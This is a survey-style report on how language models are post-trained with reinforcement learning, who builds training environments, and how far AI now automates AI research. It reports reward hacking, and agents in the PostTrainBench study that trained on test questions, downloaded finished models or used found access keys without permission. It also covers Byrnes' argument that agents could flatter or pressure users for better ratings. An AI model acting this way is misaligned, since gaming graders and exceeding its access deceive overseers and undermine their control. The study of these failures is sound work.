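Reinforcement learning needs far less text than pretraining, but it needs a score for every attempt. In a game, the rules provide one. David Silver and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind trained a Go program this way in *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (2017). The original AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, had learned partly from human experts' moves. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, started with random moves and played only against itself. A search through possible continuations picked each move, while a neural network learned to predict the search's choice and the winner of the game. The improved network then made the next search stronger. After three days of training, AlphaGo Zero beat the original AlphaGo by 100 games to 0, according to Axios' *New AlphaGo AI learns without help from humans*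 (2017).

AlphaGo Zero used no human games, but its developers gave it the rules of Go, including the rule for determining who has won. There is no such rule for determining whether a letter of complaint is well written, so developers of language models began by asking people to judge.

### Training on human ratings

In 2022, Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT with the help of about 40 contractors. The work had four steps:

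1. Demonstrations. The contractors wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts, and GPT-3 learned to predict them token by token.
2. Comparisons. For about 33,000 prompts, the contractors ranked between four and nine answers from best to worst. Ranking nine answers gives 36 pairs.
3. Reward model. A second language model learned to give each answer a score that matched the rankings.
4. Optimization. InstructGPT answered about 31,000 more prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and reinforcement learning made high-scoring answers more likely.

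The third step turns a difference between two scores into a probability:

P(people prefer answer A to answer B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the probability that the contractors prefer A is 73%. The training penalty is again −ln p, so it is 0.31 if they preferred A and 1.31 if they preferred B. In the fourth step, InstructGPT also lost points for moving too far from the model trained on demonstrations. Otherwise, a model can drift towards odd text that the reward model happens to score highly.

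The contractors preferred answers from a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to those from the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. Training on a few tens of thousands of prompts had changed the behavior of a model pretrained on 300 billion tokens. But a reward model learns both its raters' standards and their mistakes, such as preferring answers that agree with their own views.

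Later in 2022, Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic introduced Constitutional AI, which replaced some of the raters with a model. The model criticized and rewrote its own answers according to written principles. A model then chose which of two answers better fitted a principle, and those choices trained the reward model. People still rated helpfulness, but their only input on harmlessness was a short list of principles. *SPADE* (2026) describes a 2024 method that went further, Self-Rewarding Language Models, in which a model judges its own answers to produce preference data. A model that judges itself may miss the errors it makes.

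### Rewards from a checker

A computer can mark some tasks without human ratings, by comparing the answer to a mathematics problem with the known solution or by running a program's tests. OpenAI trained o1 on problems of this kind in 2024, and in January 2025 DeepSeek described how it had trained DeepSeek-R1. Researchers call this approach reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

DeepSeek's algorithm, GRPO, has the model attempt each problem several times and compares the attempts with one another:

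advantage = (reward − mean reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Suppose the model makes eight attempts and two are right. A right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, so the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each right attempt has an advantage of 0.75/0.433, or about +1.73, and each wrong one −0.25/0.433, or about −0.58. The algorithm makes the tokens in the two right attempts more likely and those in the other six less likely, in proportion to these advantages.

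The checker marks only the final answer, so a mistaken step in a successful attempt is reinforced as much as a sound one. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proves that training still favours correct reasoning on average, provided that correct reasoning reaches the right answer more often than flawed reasoning does and the model makes many attempts at each problem. For example, if half the attempts use correct reasoning and succeed 90% of the time, while the other half use flawed reasoning and succeed 20% of the time, the average advantage is about +0.70 for correct reasoning and −0.70 for flawed reasoning.

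DeepSeek first tried the method on a pretrained model that had seen no worked examples. The result, R1-Zero, was good at mathematics, but its answers were hard to read and mixed languages. DeepSeek gave R1 worked examples before the reinforcement learning. Wen and colleagues think that, in ideal conditions, people would only have to prepare a broad set of questions and answers.

### Tasks a model sets for itself

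Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, had the model write the questions too. Each task is built from a Python program, an input and the resulting output. In two kinds of task, the model has to work out the output or find an input that produces it. In the third, it has to write the program from examples of inputs and outputs. Training repeats four steps:

1. The model sees some of its earlier tasks and writes a different one.
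2. Python runs the program twice. The software rejects the task if the program fails, gives two different outputs or uses a package that might do damage. Otherwise, the output becomes part of the answer key.
3. The model tries to solve the task, and Python checks the result.
4. Reinforcement learning rewards the model for right answers and for useful tasks.

A task's score is 1 minus the share of attempts that succeed, or 0 if all of them succeed or all fail. A task solved in two of eight attempts scores 0.75, and a task solved in seven of eight scores 0.125. Zhao and colleagues say they want tasks of moderate difficulty, but this formula gives the highest scores to tasks that the model rarely solves.

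They trained a 7-billion-parameter coding model from the Qwen family this way. Its average score rose from 56.6 to 61.6 on coding tests and from 23.9 to 39.1 on mathematics tests. Its overall average was 1.8 points higher than that of the best comparable model, which had trained on 57,000 collected problems. The gains grew with model size, from 5.7 points at 3 billion parameters to 13.2 at 14 billion. But the method added only 3.2 points to Llama 3.1 8B, less than the 4.5 from training on collected problems. The Llama model also produced some reasoning that worried them.

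The "zero" refers only to the training problems. The model had already learned from an enormous amount of human text and code, and people also supplied the Python executor, the three kinds of task, the required answer format and the list of forbidden packages. Much of the mathematical knowledge behind the 15-point gain probably came from pretraining, because solving puzzles about programs can hardly have taught the model all of it.

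Later systems extend the idea to tasks that are harder to check. *Learning What to Practice* (2026) compares several of these systems. R-Zero writes mathematics questions, rewarding those that leave the solver uncertain and penalizing repetition. Agent0 adds tools and treats the most common of several answers as correct, so an error the model makes consistently would be marked correct. R-Few brings back outside material as labeled examples, and SPICE does so as documents from which a model draws questions and answers. SPADE uses synthetic environments that a computer can run, and *J-Zero* (2026) adds a judge to the usual challenger and solver.

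According to *Hallucination Self-Play* (2026), most of this work still concerns code and mathematics because those fields have reliable checkers. The paper's system trains a hallucination detector on answers that other models generate, sometimes under instructions to stay faithful.

One experiment doesn't even use a pretrained model. In *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, Cowsik and Dolev (2026) start two models from random numbers. One writes small programs that output strings of bytes, and the other learns to predict the bytes. As they train longer, the second model improves predictably on natural data it has never seen. This is only a proof of concept, and random programs can't supply facts such as birthdays.

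### New abilities or more dependable ones

Researchers disagree about whether verifiable rewards give a model new abilities or only make its existing ones more dependable. Most of the evidence uses a measure called pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, then:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Training can raise pass@1 and lower pass@256, as in this invented example with two problems:

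| | Problem A, one attempt | Problem B, one attempt | Average pass@1 | Average pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30% | 1% | 15.5% | 96.2% |
| After training | 90% | 0% | 45.0% | 50.0% |

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found this pattern in mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On one mathematics test, an original 32-billion-parameter model was about nine points ahead at 128 attempts. In a separate experiment, the share of training problems solved in one attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved within 256 attempts kept falling.

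The original model could already solve almost all the problems that the trained model could solve, and it gave high probability to the trained model's solutions. Distillation from a stronger model, by contrast, extended the range of problems a model could solve. Yue and colleagues concluded that current reinforcement learning works within the limits of the original model.

Wen and colleagues replied that a model can reach the right answer through bad reasoning, especially when it has hundreds of attempts. When they counted only answers whose reasoning another model judged correct, a trained 32-billion-parameter model stayed ahead of the original at every number of attempts up to 1,024. But Yue and colleagues had already checked some reasoning by hand. Of the 25 hardest school mathematics questions that the original model answered, 24 had at least one properly reasoned solution, compared with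 23 of 25 for the trained model. They also found the same pattern in programming, where lucky guesses rarely pass all the tests, so guessing explains at most part of the result.

A better reply is that training continues on problems the model can already solve. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* that a model that solves a problem once in eight attempts is almost certain to solve it at least once in 256. Further training on that problem can't improve its pass@256, but it can make the model less likely to find uncommon solutions to other problems. On two difficult tests, continuing from the fifth pass through the training problems to the twentieth raised average pass@1 only from 37.3% to 37.7% and cut pass@256 from 75.2% to 70.6%.

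The team tracked individual problems and found that some the original model had failed 256 times had become solvable. A larger number had gone from solvable to unsolved, which hid the gain in the average. The team then designed a method that gives most weight to problems the model has rarely or never solved. The model can learn even from a problem it fails every time, because the method makes the failed attempts less likely and so leaves more probability for others. Under GRPO's formula, when all eight attempts fail, their advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from them.

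| Model | MATH-500, pass@1 | MATH-500, pass@256 | AIME 2025, pass@1 | AIME 2025, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.5% | 96.2% | 7.4% | 53.3% |
| Trained with GRPO | 77.5% | 93.0% | 10.8% | 46.7% |
| Chen and colleagues' method | 75.6% | 96.6% | 9.9% | 63.3% |

The AIME 2025 competition has only 30 problems, so the scores in the last column range from 14 solved problems to 19. On two other tests, the new method roughly matched the original model at 256 attempts. These results show that the loss Yue and colleagues found is avoidable, but they are weaker evidence of new abilities. If a model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts on average, it has a 77% chance of failing all 256, and the problem will then look like one it can't solve at all.

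Adding a few solutions from a teacher has a larger effect. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) picked 20 problems near the limit of a model's ability, had a teacher write out solutions, and then applied ordinary reinforcement learning. After three rounds of this, average pass@256 was 9.8 points higher than for the original models, while reinforcement learning alone had lowered it by 0.5 points. This fits what Yue and colleagues found about distillation, since the new solutions came from a teacher.

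Experiments on combining skills give mixed results. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) used a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. After reinforcement learning, models could solve puzzles with more numbers than in training, and with arrangements that were not in their training. In *Select and Improve* (2026), models that had seen two-part problems learned to solve problems with three to five parts, but models without those examples did not improve, even though they had the separate skills. *OMEGA* (2025) found accuracy near zero on most problems that needed a new strategy.

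Studies of models' internal workings also disagree. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) reports 13 features linked to reasoning that emerged only during reinforcement learning. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) found that training changed the model's outputs but not its internal representation of arithmetic errors.

Yue and colleagues had suggested that agents might be different, since they act, see what happens and act again. Zhu, Jin and colleagues reported such a difference in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (November 2026). On four kinds of task, including programming and database queries, trained agents beat the original models at every number of attempts tested.

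The trained agents' individual steps were no better on average. When a 4-billion-parameter model and its trained version faced the same situation, the trained one chose the better step 46.8% of the time in programming and 42.8% in a grid game. After the researchers deliberately inserted an error, those figures rose to 67.3% and 65.7%. Starting from such errors, the trained agent finished 38.5% of the programming tasks, and the original model finished 22.9%. The trained agent needed time to recover, and its advantage shrank or disappeared when the researchers allowed fewer steps.

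Over a long task, it is hard to distinguish a new ability from a more dependable one. If a job has 30 steps that must all go right, an agent with an 80% chance of success at each step finishes about one job in 800, and has only a 27% chance of finishing at least once in 256 attempts. At 95% per step, an agent finishes about one job in five. Only the second agent is useful, even though it may do nothing that the first can't sometimes do.

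For single-answer mathematics, the evidence favors Yue and colleagues' description of ordinary training, but not the claim that reinforcement learning can never go further. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, similarly holds that training sharpens what a model can already do and may add something near the edge of its competence. What the model learned beforehand matters either way. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* reports that reinforcement learning was more stable and reached a higher level when pretraining had included examples of agents at work. Nearly all these studies used models with 32 billion parameters or fewer, so they are a poor guide to how much the largest companies gain from much longer training.

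### Who builds the training environments

An agent practices in a training environment, which might be a copy of a spreadsheet program, a travel website or a software project. Each task has an instruction and a grader, which may be a set of tests or a language model that marks the work against a written rubric.

Barber and Denain, writing for Epoch AI, asked 18 people in the business how training environments are made and sold. Specialist start-ups build many of them. Companies such as Surge and Mercor used to sell mainly human-labeled data and now sell environments too, and AI developers have their own teams to build them. A simple copy of a website costs around $20,000, and a faithful copy of a product such as Slack can cost $300,000. Most tasks cost between $200 and $2,000 each.

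Anthropic had reportedly discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments in the year from September 2025. If all of it went on tasks, $1 billion would buy 500,000 to 5 million of them at those prices. The sum is still small compared with the cost of computing, which was projected at about $19 billion for OpenAI's research and development in 2026.

Much of the money pays for human expertise. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, notes that pretraining could draw on the whole internet, while people have to build most reinforcement learning tasks from scratch. In a talk Sequoia Capital published as *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat*, a supplier of experts said its experts had worked 2.5 million hours in a single quarter, equal to about 4,800 people working full time. The supplier sells this labor, so it has reason to stress how much of it developers need.

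Models do some of the building. The same speaker said they were involved "meaningfully", but neither the speaker nor Barber and Denain gave a percentage, and the share clearly varies. AliceAI's developers generated examples of tool use in synthetic environments and converted existing text into more examples. One researcher told Barber and Denain that many copies of websites are useless because their makers had a model write them and left the bugs in. Another worried about how to stop contractors from passing off a model's work as their own.

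People who build tasks worry most about reward hacking, in which a model earns the reward without doing the job. For example, a model asked to repair a program might look up a later version of the code that already contains the repair. Tasks also need to be of suitable difficulty, because if every attempt fails or every attempt succeeds, GRPO has no difference in reward to learn from. Several interviewees wanted a success rate of at least 2% or 3% at the start. Finding experts was easier than managing them and checking their work.

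### The "Era of Experience"

Silver, who led the AlphaGo Zero work, thinks human judgment will eventually hold models back. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) argue that developers have used, or will soon use, most of the human data in mathematics, programming and science that could still improve a strong model. Imitation also can't produce discoveries that nobody has made yet. Human ratings have a similar limit, because raters will mark down an unusual idea if they don't see why it is good.

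Silver and Richard Sutton, another pioneer of reinforcement learning, therefore want agents to learn over months or years from the consequences of their actions. A health assistant's reward could depend on the user's resting heart rate and sleep, and a tutor's on exam results. The user would choose the goal and report how satisfied they were, and the system would adjust the reward based on that feedback. People would supply a little data and the agent would gather the rest. Their best example is AlphaProof, a program that won a medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It began with about 100,000 formal proofs by people and generated another 100 million with a proof checker.

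AlphaProof had a perfect checker, however, and few subjects outside mathematics have one. A resting heart rate, for example, changes slowly and for many reasons, so an agent would struggle to tell which advice had helped. Developers have since moved toward Silver and Sutton's proposal by spending heavily on practice, but this practice mostly takes place in copies of websites and offices, with graders that people prepared in advance.

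Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, raises a different objection in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*. Byrnes agrees that such agents could become very powerful, but rejects the suggestion that developers already know, even in outline, how to make them obey people or care about human welfare. An agent rewarded for a user's reported satisfaction could raise its score by helping the user, flattering them or pressing them for a better report. More human feedback doesn't obviously help if the agent can influence it.

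One answer is that an agent would try such tricks early, while still too weak to succeed, and training would discourage them. Experience with today's graders gives this some support, since Barber and Denain report that models became less prone to reward hacking over the previous year. But the people they interviewed still named reward hacking as their chief concern, even though a person can at least inspect and fix the grader in their environments.

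## How much of the design work AI now does, 2023 to 2026

Building tasks and graders is only part of making a model. Someone also has to choose what the model should be good at, think of ways to achieve that, write the code, run experiments, judge the results and allocate computing power. In 2023 people did nearly all of this. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, describes how early chatbots supplied short pieces of code, which engineers copied into their text editors. AI now writes most of the code at some companies and runs many of the experiments. There is much less evidence that it chooses aims or allocates computing power.

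### Who writes the code

Anthropic calculates that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company added to its main codebase in May 2026. Before February 2025, when Anthropic launched its coding agent Claude Code, the share was in the low single digits. The 80% figure is based on lines of production software that Anthropic can trace to Claude. The company's leaders have put the share at 90% or more, but their estimate includes scripts and experimental code.

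The typical Anthropic engineer added eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures quantity, not quality. In a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview, then a new model, as they would have without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

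People can badly misjudge how much AI helps them. In a trial with the tools of early 2025, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that developers took 19% longer over tasks when they could use AI, although they felt faster. The 19% is out of date because the tools have improved so much since then, but the developers' mistake is a good reason to distrust polls. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research, an AI safety group, also considers what the claim would mean literally. AI would have to be as useful to Anthropic as having every technical employee do four hours' work in each hour, including time spent in meetings and thinking, which Redwood considers very unlikely.

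Google's figures show that code written mostly by AI can still need a lot of human work. According to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), AI writes over 75% of production code at Google DeepMind. Between April and September 2026, the share of code changes in which AI did about three-quarters of the work rose from 44% to 91%, but 88% of changes needed repeated guidance or contributions from a person. If the 91% and the 88% cover the same changes, at least 79% of changes were done mostly by AI but also needed a person's help.

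### AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, searches for better programs instead of writing a single one on request. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) compares the search to natural selection. A language model changes some of the best programs found so far. An evaluator, which the user usually provides, runs and scores each new version. AlphaEvolve adds the best versions to its collection, and the model then changes those.

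The collection also has to stay varied, or programs descended from an early leader will crowd out designs that need longer to become good. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes two ways to prevent this. The software can evolve groups of programs separately, or it can keep the best program of each type, such as the best short one and the best long one.

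Suppose a firm wants a program that packs parcels into vans, and the evaluator counts the vans used. The first program needs 100 vans and a changed version needs 97, so the changed version is kept. But if the evaluator checks only the parcels' weight, a program that ignores their size might use only 60 vans, even though the parcels wouldn't fit in them.

*Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of mathematical work with AlphaEvolve, found that experts spent many months working out the hidden constraints and the scoring that would guide the system to valid solutions. They also supplied a description of the problem and a starting program. AlphaEvolve generated many of the ideas for improving the program, using the experts' definition of an improvement.

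Google has used AlphaEvolve on its own data center scheduling, matrix multiplication routines, circuit design and compiler output, according to the survey *Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025). When Google DeepMind announced the system, it reported that one improved routine ran 23% faster and cut Gemini's training time by 1%. The total fell so little because the routine had taken up only about a twentieth of the training time. A 1% saving is valuable when training costs many millions of dollars, but it is a small step towards AI that designs its successor.

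### A learning rule that people didn't write

In reinforcement learning, people normally write the rule that turns an agent's experience into changes in its parameters, as DeepSeek's researchers did with GRPO. *Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Farquhar and colleagues, 2025) describes a rule that a computer found instead.

The method has two loops. In the inner loop, many agents learn to play games by following the current rule. In the outer loop, the system adjusts the rule so that agents that follow it earn more reward. The rule also determines what the agents learn to predict. Some of these predictions came to signal upcoming large rewards and moments when the agent would be unsure what to do, though no one had specified that they should.

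The resulting rule beat every existing one on a standard set of Atari games. It was developed on those same games, so results on new games are more informative. *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026) reports that the rule also worked on three benchmarks not used to develop it, and that a version developed on a wider range of games did better still.

This is a more fundamental contribution than speeding up a routine, because the learning rule is a central part of an agent's design. People still chose the games, the reward and the search method. The experiments used games with clear scores, so they don't show that a machine could find a better rule for training a language model, where a single trial takes far more computation.

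### Agents that post-train a model

*PostTrainBench* (2026) tests how well AI agents can post-train language models. An agent receives a pretrained model, a target test and ten hours on one Nvidia H100 chip, which would cost about $20 at $2 an hour. It has to find or create data, choose a training method, run the training and decide what to try next. The paper compares the results with the versions that the original developers post-trained.

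In March 2026 the best agent averaged 23.2%, compared with 51.1% for the developers' versions. Some agents cheated by training on the test questions, downloading a finished model instead of training one, or using access keys they had found to generate data without permission.

By November the gap was smaller. *TrainExplorer* (2026) gives these scores for Qwen3-4B, a small model from Alibaba. The agent is OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the best of the general-purpose agents compared:

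| Test | Subject | Agent's version | Alibaba's version |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | Competition mathematics | 15.0% | 26.7% |
| ArenaHard | Difficult user requests | 13.6% | 49.2% |
| BFCL | Using software tools | 93.5% | 84.0% |
| GPQA | Advanced science | 30.5% | 33.3% |
| GSM8K | School mathematics | 75.0% | 82.2% |
| HealthBench | Health conversations | 27.5% | 29.6% |
| HumanEval | Short programs | 56.1% | 70.1% |
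| Weighted average | | 36.5% | 44.8% |

The pretrained model averaged 4.5%, so the agent achieved about 79% of the improvement Alibaba's team did. The agents' scores were uneven. Claude Opus 4.8 reached 37.2% on ArenaHard but only 47.0% on BFCL, and two other agents scored zero on BFCL. The November figures cover only one pretrained model, so comparing 36.5% with March's 23.2% doesn't give a reliable rate of progress.

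The comparison with human teams is unfair to both sides. Developers can use much more than ten chip-hours, but they need one model that handles many tasks, while the agent could train for one test at a time. An agent whose model beats Alibaba's on BFCL has therefore not necessarily made a better assistant.

Researchers are now building systems specifically to automate post-training. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) describes one that organizes its attempts at finding data into a tree and records what worked, and another that divides the job into fixed stages such as planning, training and evaluation. RSI-Dojo generates post-training tasks for agents to practice on, so that a model learns to do the work instead of relying on a workflow that people designed.

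Anthropic has a narrower test of experimental work. Claude receives code that trains a small model and must make it run as fast as possible while still passing correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Mythos Preview averaged about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. The starting code leaves a lot of room for improvement, so the result is no reason to expect a 52-fold speed-up in real training. The test is still good evidence that Claude beats skilled people at experiments with a fixed goal and a quick, exact measure of success.

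### Ideas, judgment and aims

Anthropic has also given agents an open research question, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. A score of 0% meant the strong model only matched its weak supervisor, and 100% meant it did as well as when trained on correct answers. Two researchers reached about 23% in around a week. Teams of Claude agents reached 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing.

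The agents proposed the hypotheses, designed all the experiments and shared their findings, so they had research ideas of their own. But people chose the question and wrote the scoring rubric, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells. The agents also worked many more hours than the researchers.

Most research has no such score, so somebody has to judge what to do next. Anthropic found 129 moments when one of its researchers, working with Claude on an open-ended problem, had taken an unproductive turn. It gave various models the work up to that point and had them suggest a next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, compared each suggestion with the researcher's choice. It judged Claude Opus 4.5's suggestion better 51% of the time and Mythos Preview's 64% of the time.

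Anthropic chose those moments because the researcher had made a mistake, which favors the model. At 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time. At rates of 64% and 20%, a model that made every decision would win more often than it lost only if more than two-thirds of researchers' choices were mistakes. A model that only warned of likely mistakes could be useful much sooner. The judge was also a Claude model, so it may favor the same choices as the other models.

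Models also do some of the routine judging. Claude automatically reviews every proposed change to Anthropic's code. The company estimates that these reviews would have caught about a third of the bugs that engineers missed when writing and approving code and that later caused failures of its website, claude.ai.

Public evidence on who allocates computing power is scarce. Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind advances in recursive AI self-improvement* (2026), a short news item, reports that agents already control part of the computing resources for developing the next Gemini models. That control could range from choosing the order of small jobs to assigning thousands of chips. By contrast, Anthropic still finds that Claude falls well short of people at choosing goals, in both engineering and research.

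### The bottleneck calculation

AI can write most of a company's code without making its research much faster, because the remaining tasks still take time. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law:

speed-up = 1 / (1 − total time saved)

The time AI saves on coding is only a fraction of total research time. If coding takes 40 of every 100 hours of research and AI removes 90% of it, that saves 36 hours and leaves 64, so research goes at most 100/64, or 1.56, times as fast. Even if coding took no time, the limit would be 1.67.

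Now suppose that running experiments takes another 30 hours, judging the results 15, and everything else, including choosing aims, 15. These shares are invented, but they show how the limit moves as AI takes on more:

| Tasks on which AI saves 90% of the time | Hours left | Maximum speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | 64 | 1.56 |
| Coding and running experiments | 37 | 2.70 |
| Coding, running experiments and judging results | 23.5 | 4.26 |
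| Everything | 10 | 10 |

Judging results took only 15 hours, but by the time AI takes it over, so little other work is left that research speeds up by a factor of 1.57, slightly more than when AI took over 40 hours of coding. If AI keeps taking on tasks at a steady rate, research speeds up slowly at first and then quickly.

Delays that AI can't remove limit the speed-up. If 20 of the 30 hours for experiments are spent waiting for chips to finish a training run, automating the first three tasks leaves 41.5 hours instead of 23.5, and the speed-up is 2.4 instead of 4.3. Automation can also create work. If people need ten extra hours to review AI's code, the speed-up from automating coding falls from 1.56 to 1.35. Anthropic reports that human code review has already become a bottleneck.

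Researchers also use AI for work they would otherwise have skipped, which the calculation leaves out because it assumes they do the same work as before, only faster. In April 2026, for example, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors at Anthropic by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same work.

### What the laboratories report about speed

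The companies' accounts differ partly because they measure different things:

| Company and date | Claim | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, August 2026 | Significantly faster, but not yet by a factor of 2 | The company's own risk report |
| Google DeepMind, October 2026 | No significant speed-up from end to end | The company's own safety report |
| Anthropic, November 2026 | Models improving about twice as fast as before | An outside evaluator's analysis of test scores |
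| Google DeepMind, November 2026 | Self-improvement a major factor in recent gains | An interview with its chief |
| OpenAI, 2026 | "Early signs" of self-improvement | A company statement |

The most detailed evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the method. METR's staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing and headcount. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use its models for free.

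The main measure was an index that combines many benchmarks. Anthropic's scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR estimates that progress on clearly specified tasks is about twice as fast as before, but would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

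AI did not cause all of that acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the change, and that METR tentatively credits AI with about 80% of the current acceleration. On the 1.9 figure, AI's share of the extra 0.9 would be about 0.7, so AI alone would raise the pace to roughly 1.7 times the old one. If coding really took 40% of research time, automating it completely would not quite produce that speedup.

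Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The acceleration is also clear only when the data include models that Anthropic has not released. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the released models alone could support a different account, in which progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace.

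Anthropic's August claim compared research with AI to research without it, while METR's estimate compared the present with the past, so the two do not necessarily conflict. Anthropic was also less sure than it sounded. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the August report gave a central estimate just below 2 and described a higher true figure as plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. Benzinga (2026) adds that Anthropic's most concrete tests had begun to saturate, so they no longer registered further improvement. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but said they might already have crossed its early warning threshold.

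Google DeepMind's two statements are harder to compare. The *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found that AI had not significantly accelerated research from end to end. AI was automating some components, but people remained involved. In late November the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its growing capabilities.

Both statements could be true. In coverage of the interview, "recursive self-improvement" means AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors, which fits the report's finding about components. AI could also have contributed more to the models that Google released after Argon. But the report deserves more weight because it gives figures for how much of the coding still needs people, while Kavukcuoglu's remark included none.

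OpenAI's public claims are vaguer. *RSI Is the New AGI* quotes the company as seeing "early signs of recursive self-improvement" in current systems, a phrase that gives no indication of speed. Axios' *Models that improve on their own are AI's next big thing* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028.

### Whether people still provide the direction

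Experts disagree about the significance of AI's role in research. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology brought some of them together in July 2025, and its *When AI Builds AI* reports that some regarded this role as a mundane extension of existing software tools, while others thought it could accelerate progress dramatically and lead to extreme risks.

People chose the question and the measure of success in every experiment described here, from AlphaEvolve to Anthropic's research agents, which supports the view that humans still direct the work. *RSI Is the New AGI* notes that many observers see a large gap between agents that carry out engineers' requests and a system that improves itself.

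Anthropic replies that AI advances mostly by making something bigger, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which Claude is good at, and only rarely through great ideas. Even if Claude never learns to choose good problems, each researcher can direct far more work than before. Anthropic also suspects that models will eventually acquire judgment, as they did the ability to explain jokes.

People's share of the hours is clearly shrinking in coding and in experiments with a fixed score. The evidence that models are learning to set the direction is much weaker, and consists mainly of the 129 moments selected by Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in the answer. Hours are a poor measure of influence. An afternoon spent on AlphaEvolve's evaluator can determine whether weeks of automated search produce anything useful, so people's decisions may matter more as their hours fall.

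That influence depends on people understanding the work they direct. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) argues that existing data, mostly benchmark scores, may not reflect how far companies have automated research. It proposes measuring this directly, along with whether human oversight keeps pace. Code review is an early case, because if Claude writes code faster than engineers can read it, the engineers must either slow the work down or approve changes they haven't understood.

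## How long models can work without help, 2023 to 2026

An agent that writes code quickly saves an engineer little time if the engineer has to step in every few minutes. In 2023 Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, argued that language models would always go wrong if they worked for long enough. A model produces one token at a time, and each token has some small chance, e, of taking the answer outside the set of correct ones. The chance that an answer of n tokens is correct is then:

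P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

The chance that an answer is entirely correct shrinks exponentially as the answer gets longer, and LeCun thought only a major redesign of the models could fix this. The same arithmetic applies to the steps of a job. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has a 90% chance of completing 10 steps without an error, a 37% chance of completing 100, and almost no chance of completing 1,000.

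The calculation assumes that errors are independent, that the agent never corrects one, and that every step matters. Suppose an agent does 100 jobs of 100 steps each and makes 100 errors. If the errors are scattered at random, about 37 jobs will have none. If they all fall in the ten hardest jobs, 90 jobs will have none, at the same error rate per step.

Fixing errors makes a similar difference. If the agent notices and fixes nine in ten of its errors, only 0.1% of steps leave a lasting mistake, and its chance of completing 100 steps rises from 37% to 90%. Some mistakes are also harmless. An agent that opens the wrong file can close it and carry on.

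Chatbots in 2023 mostly wrote each answer in one pass, so they had few chances to correct themselves. Agents can run a program, read the error message and try again, though how much this helps has to be measured.

### METR's time horizon

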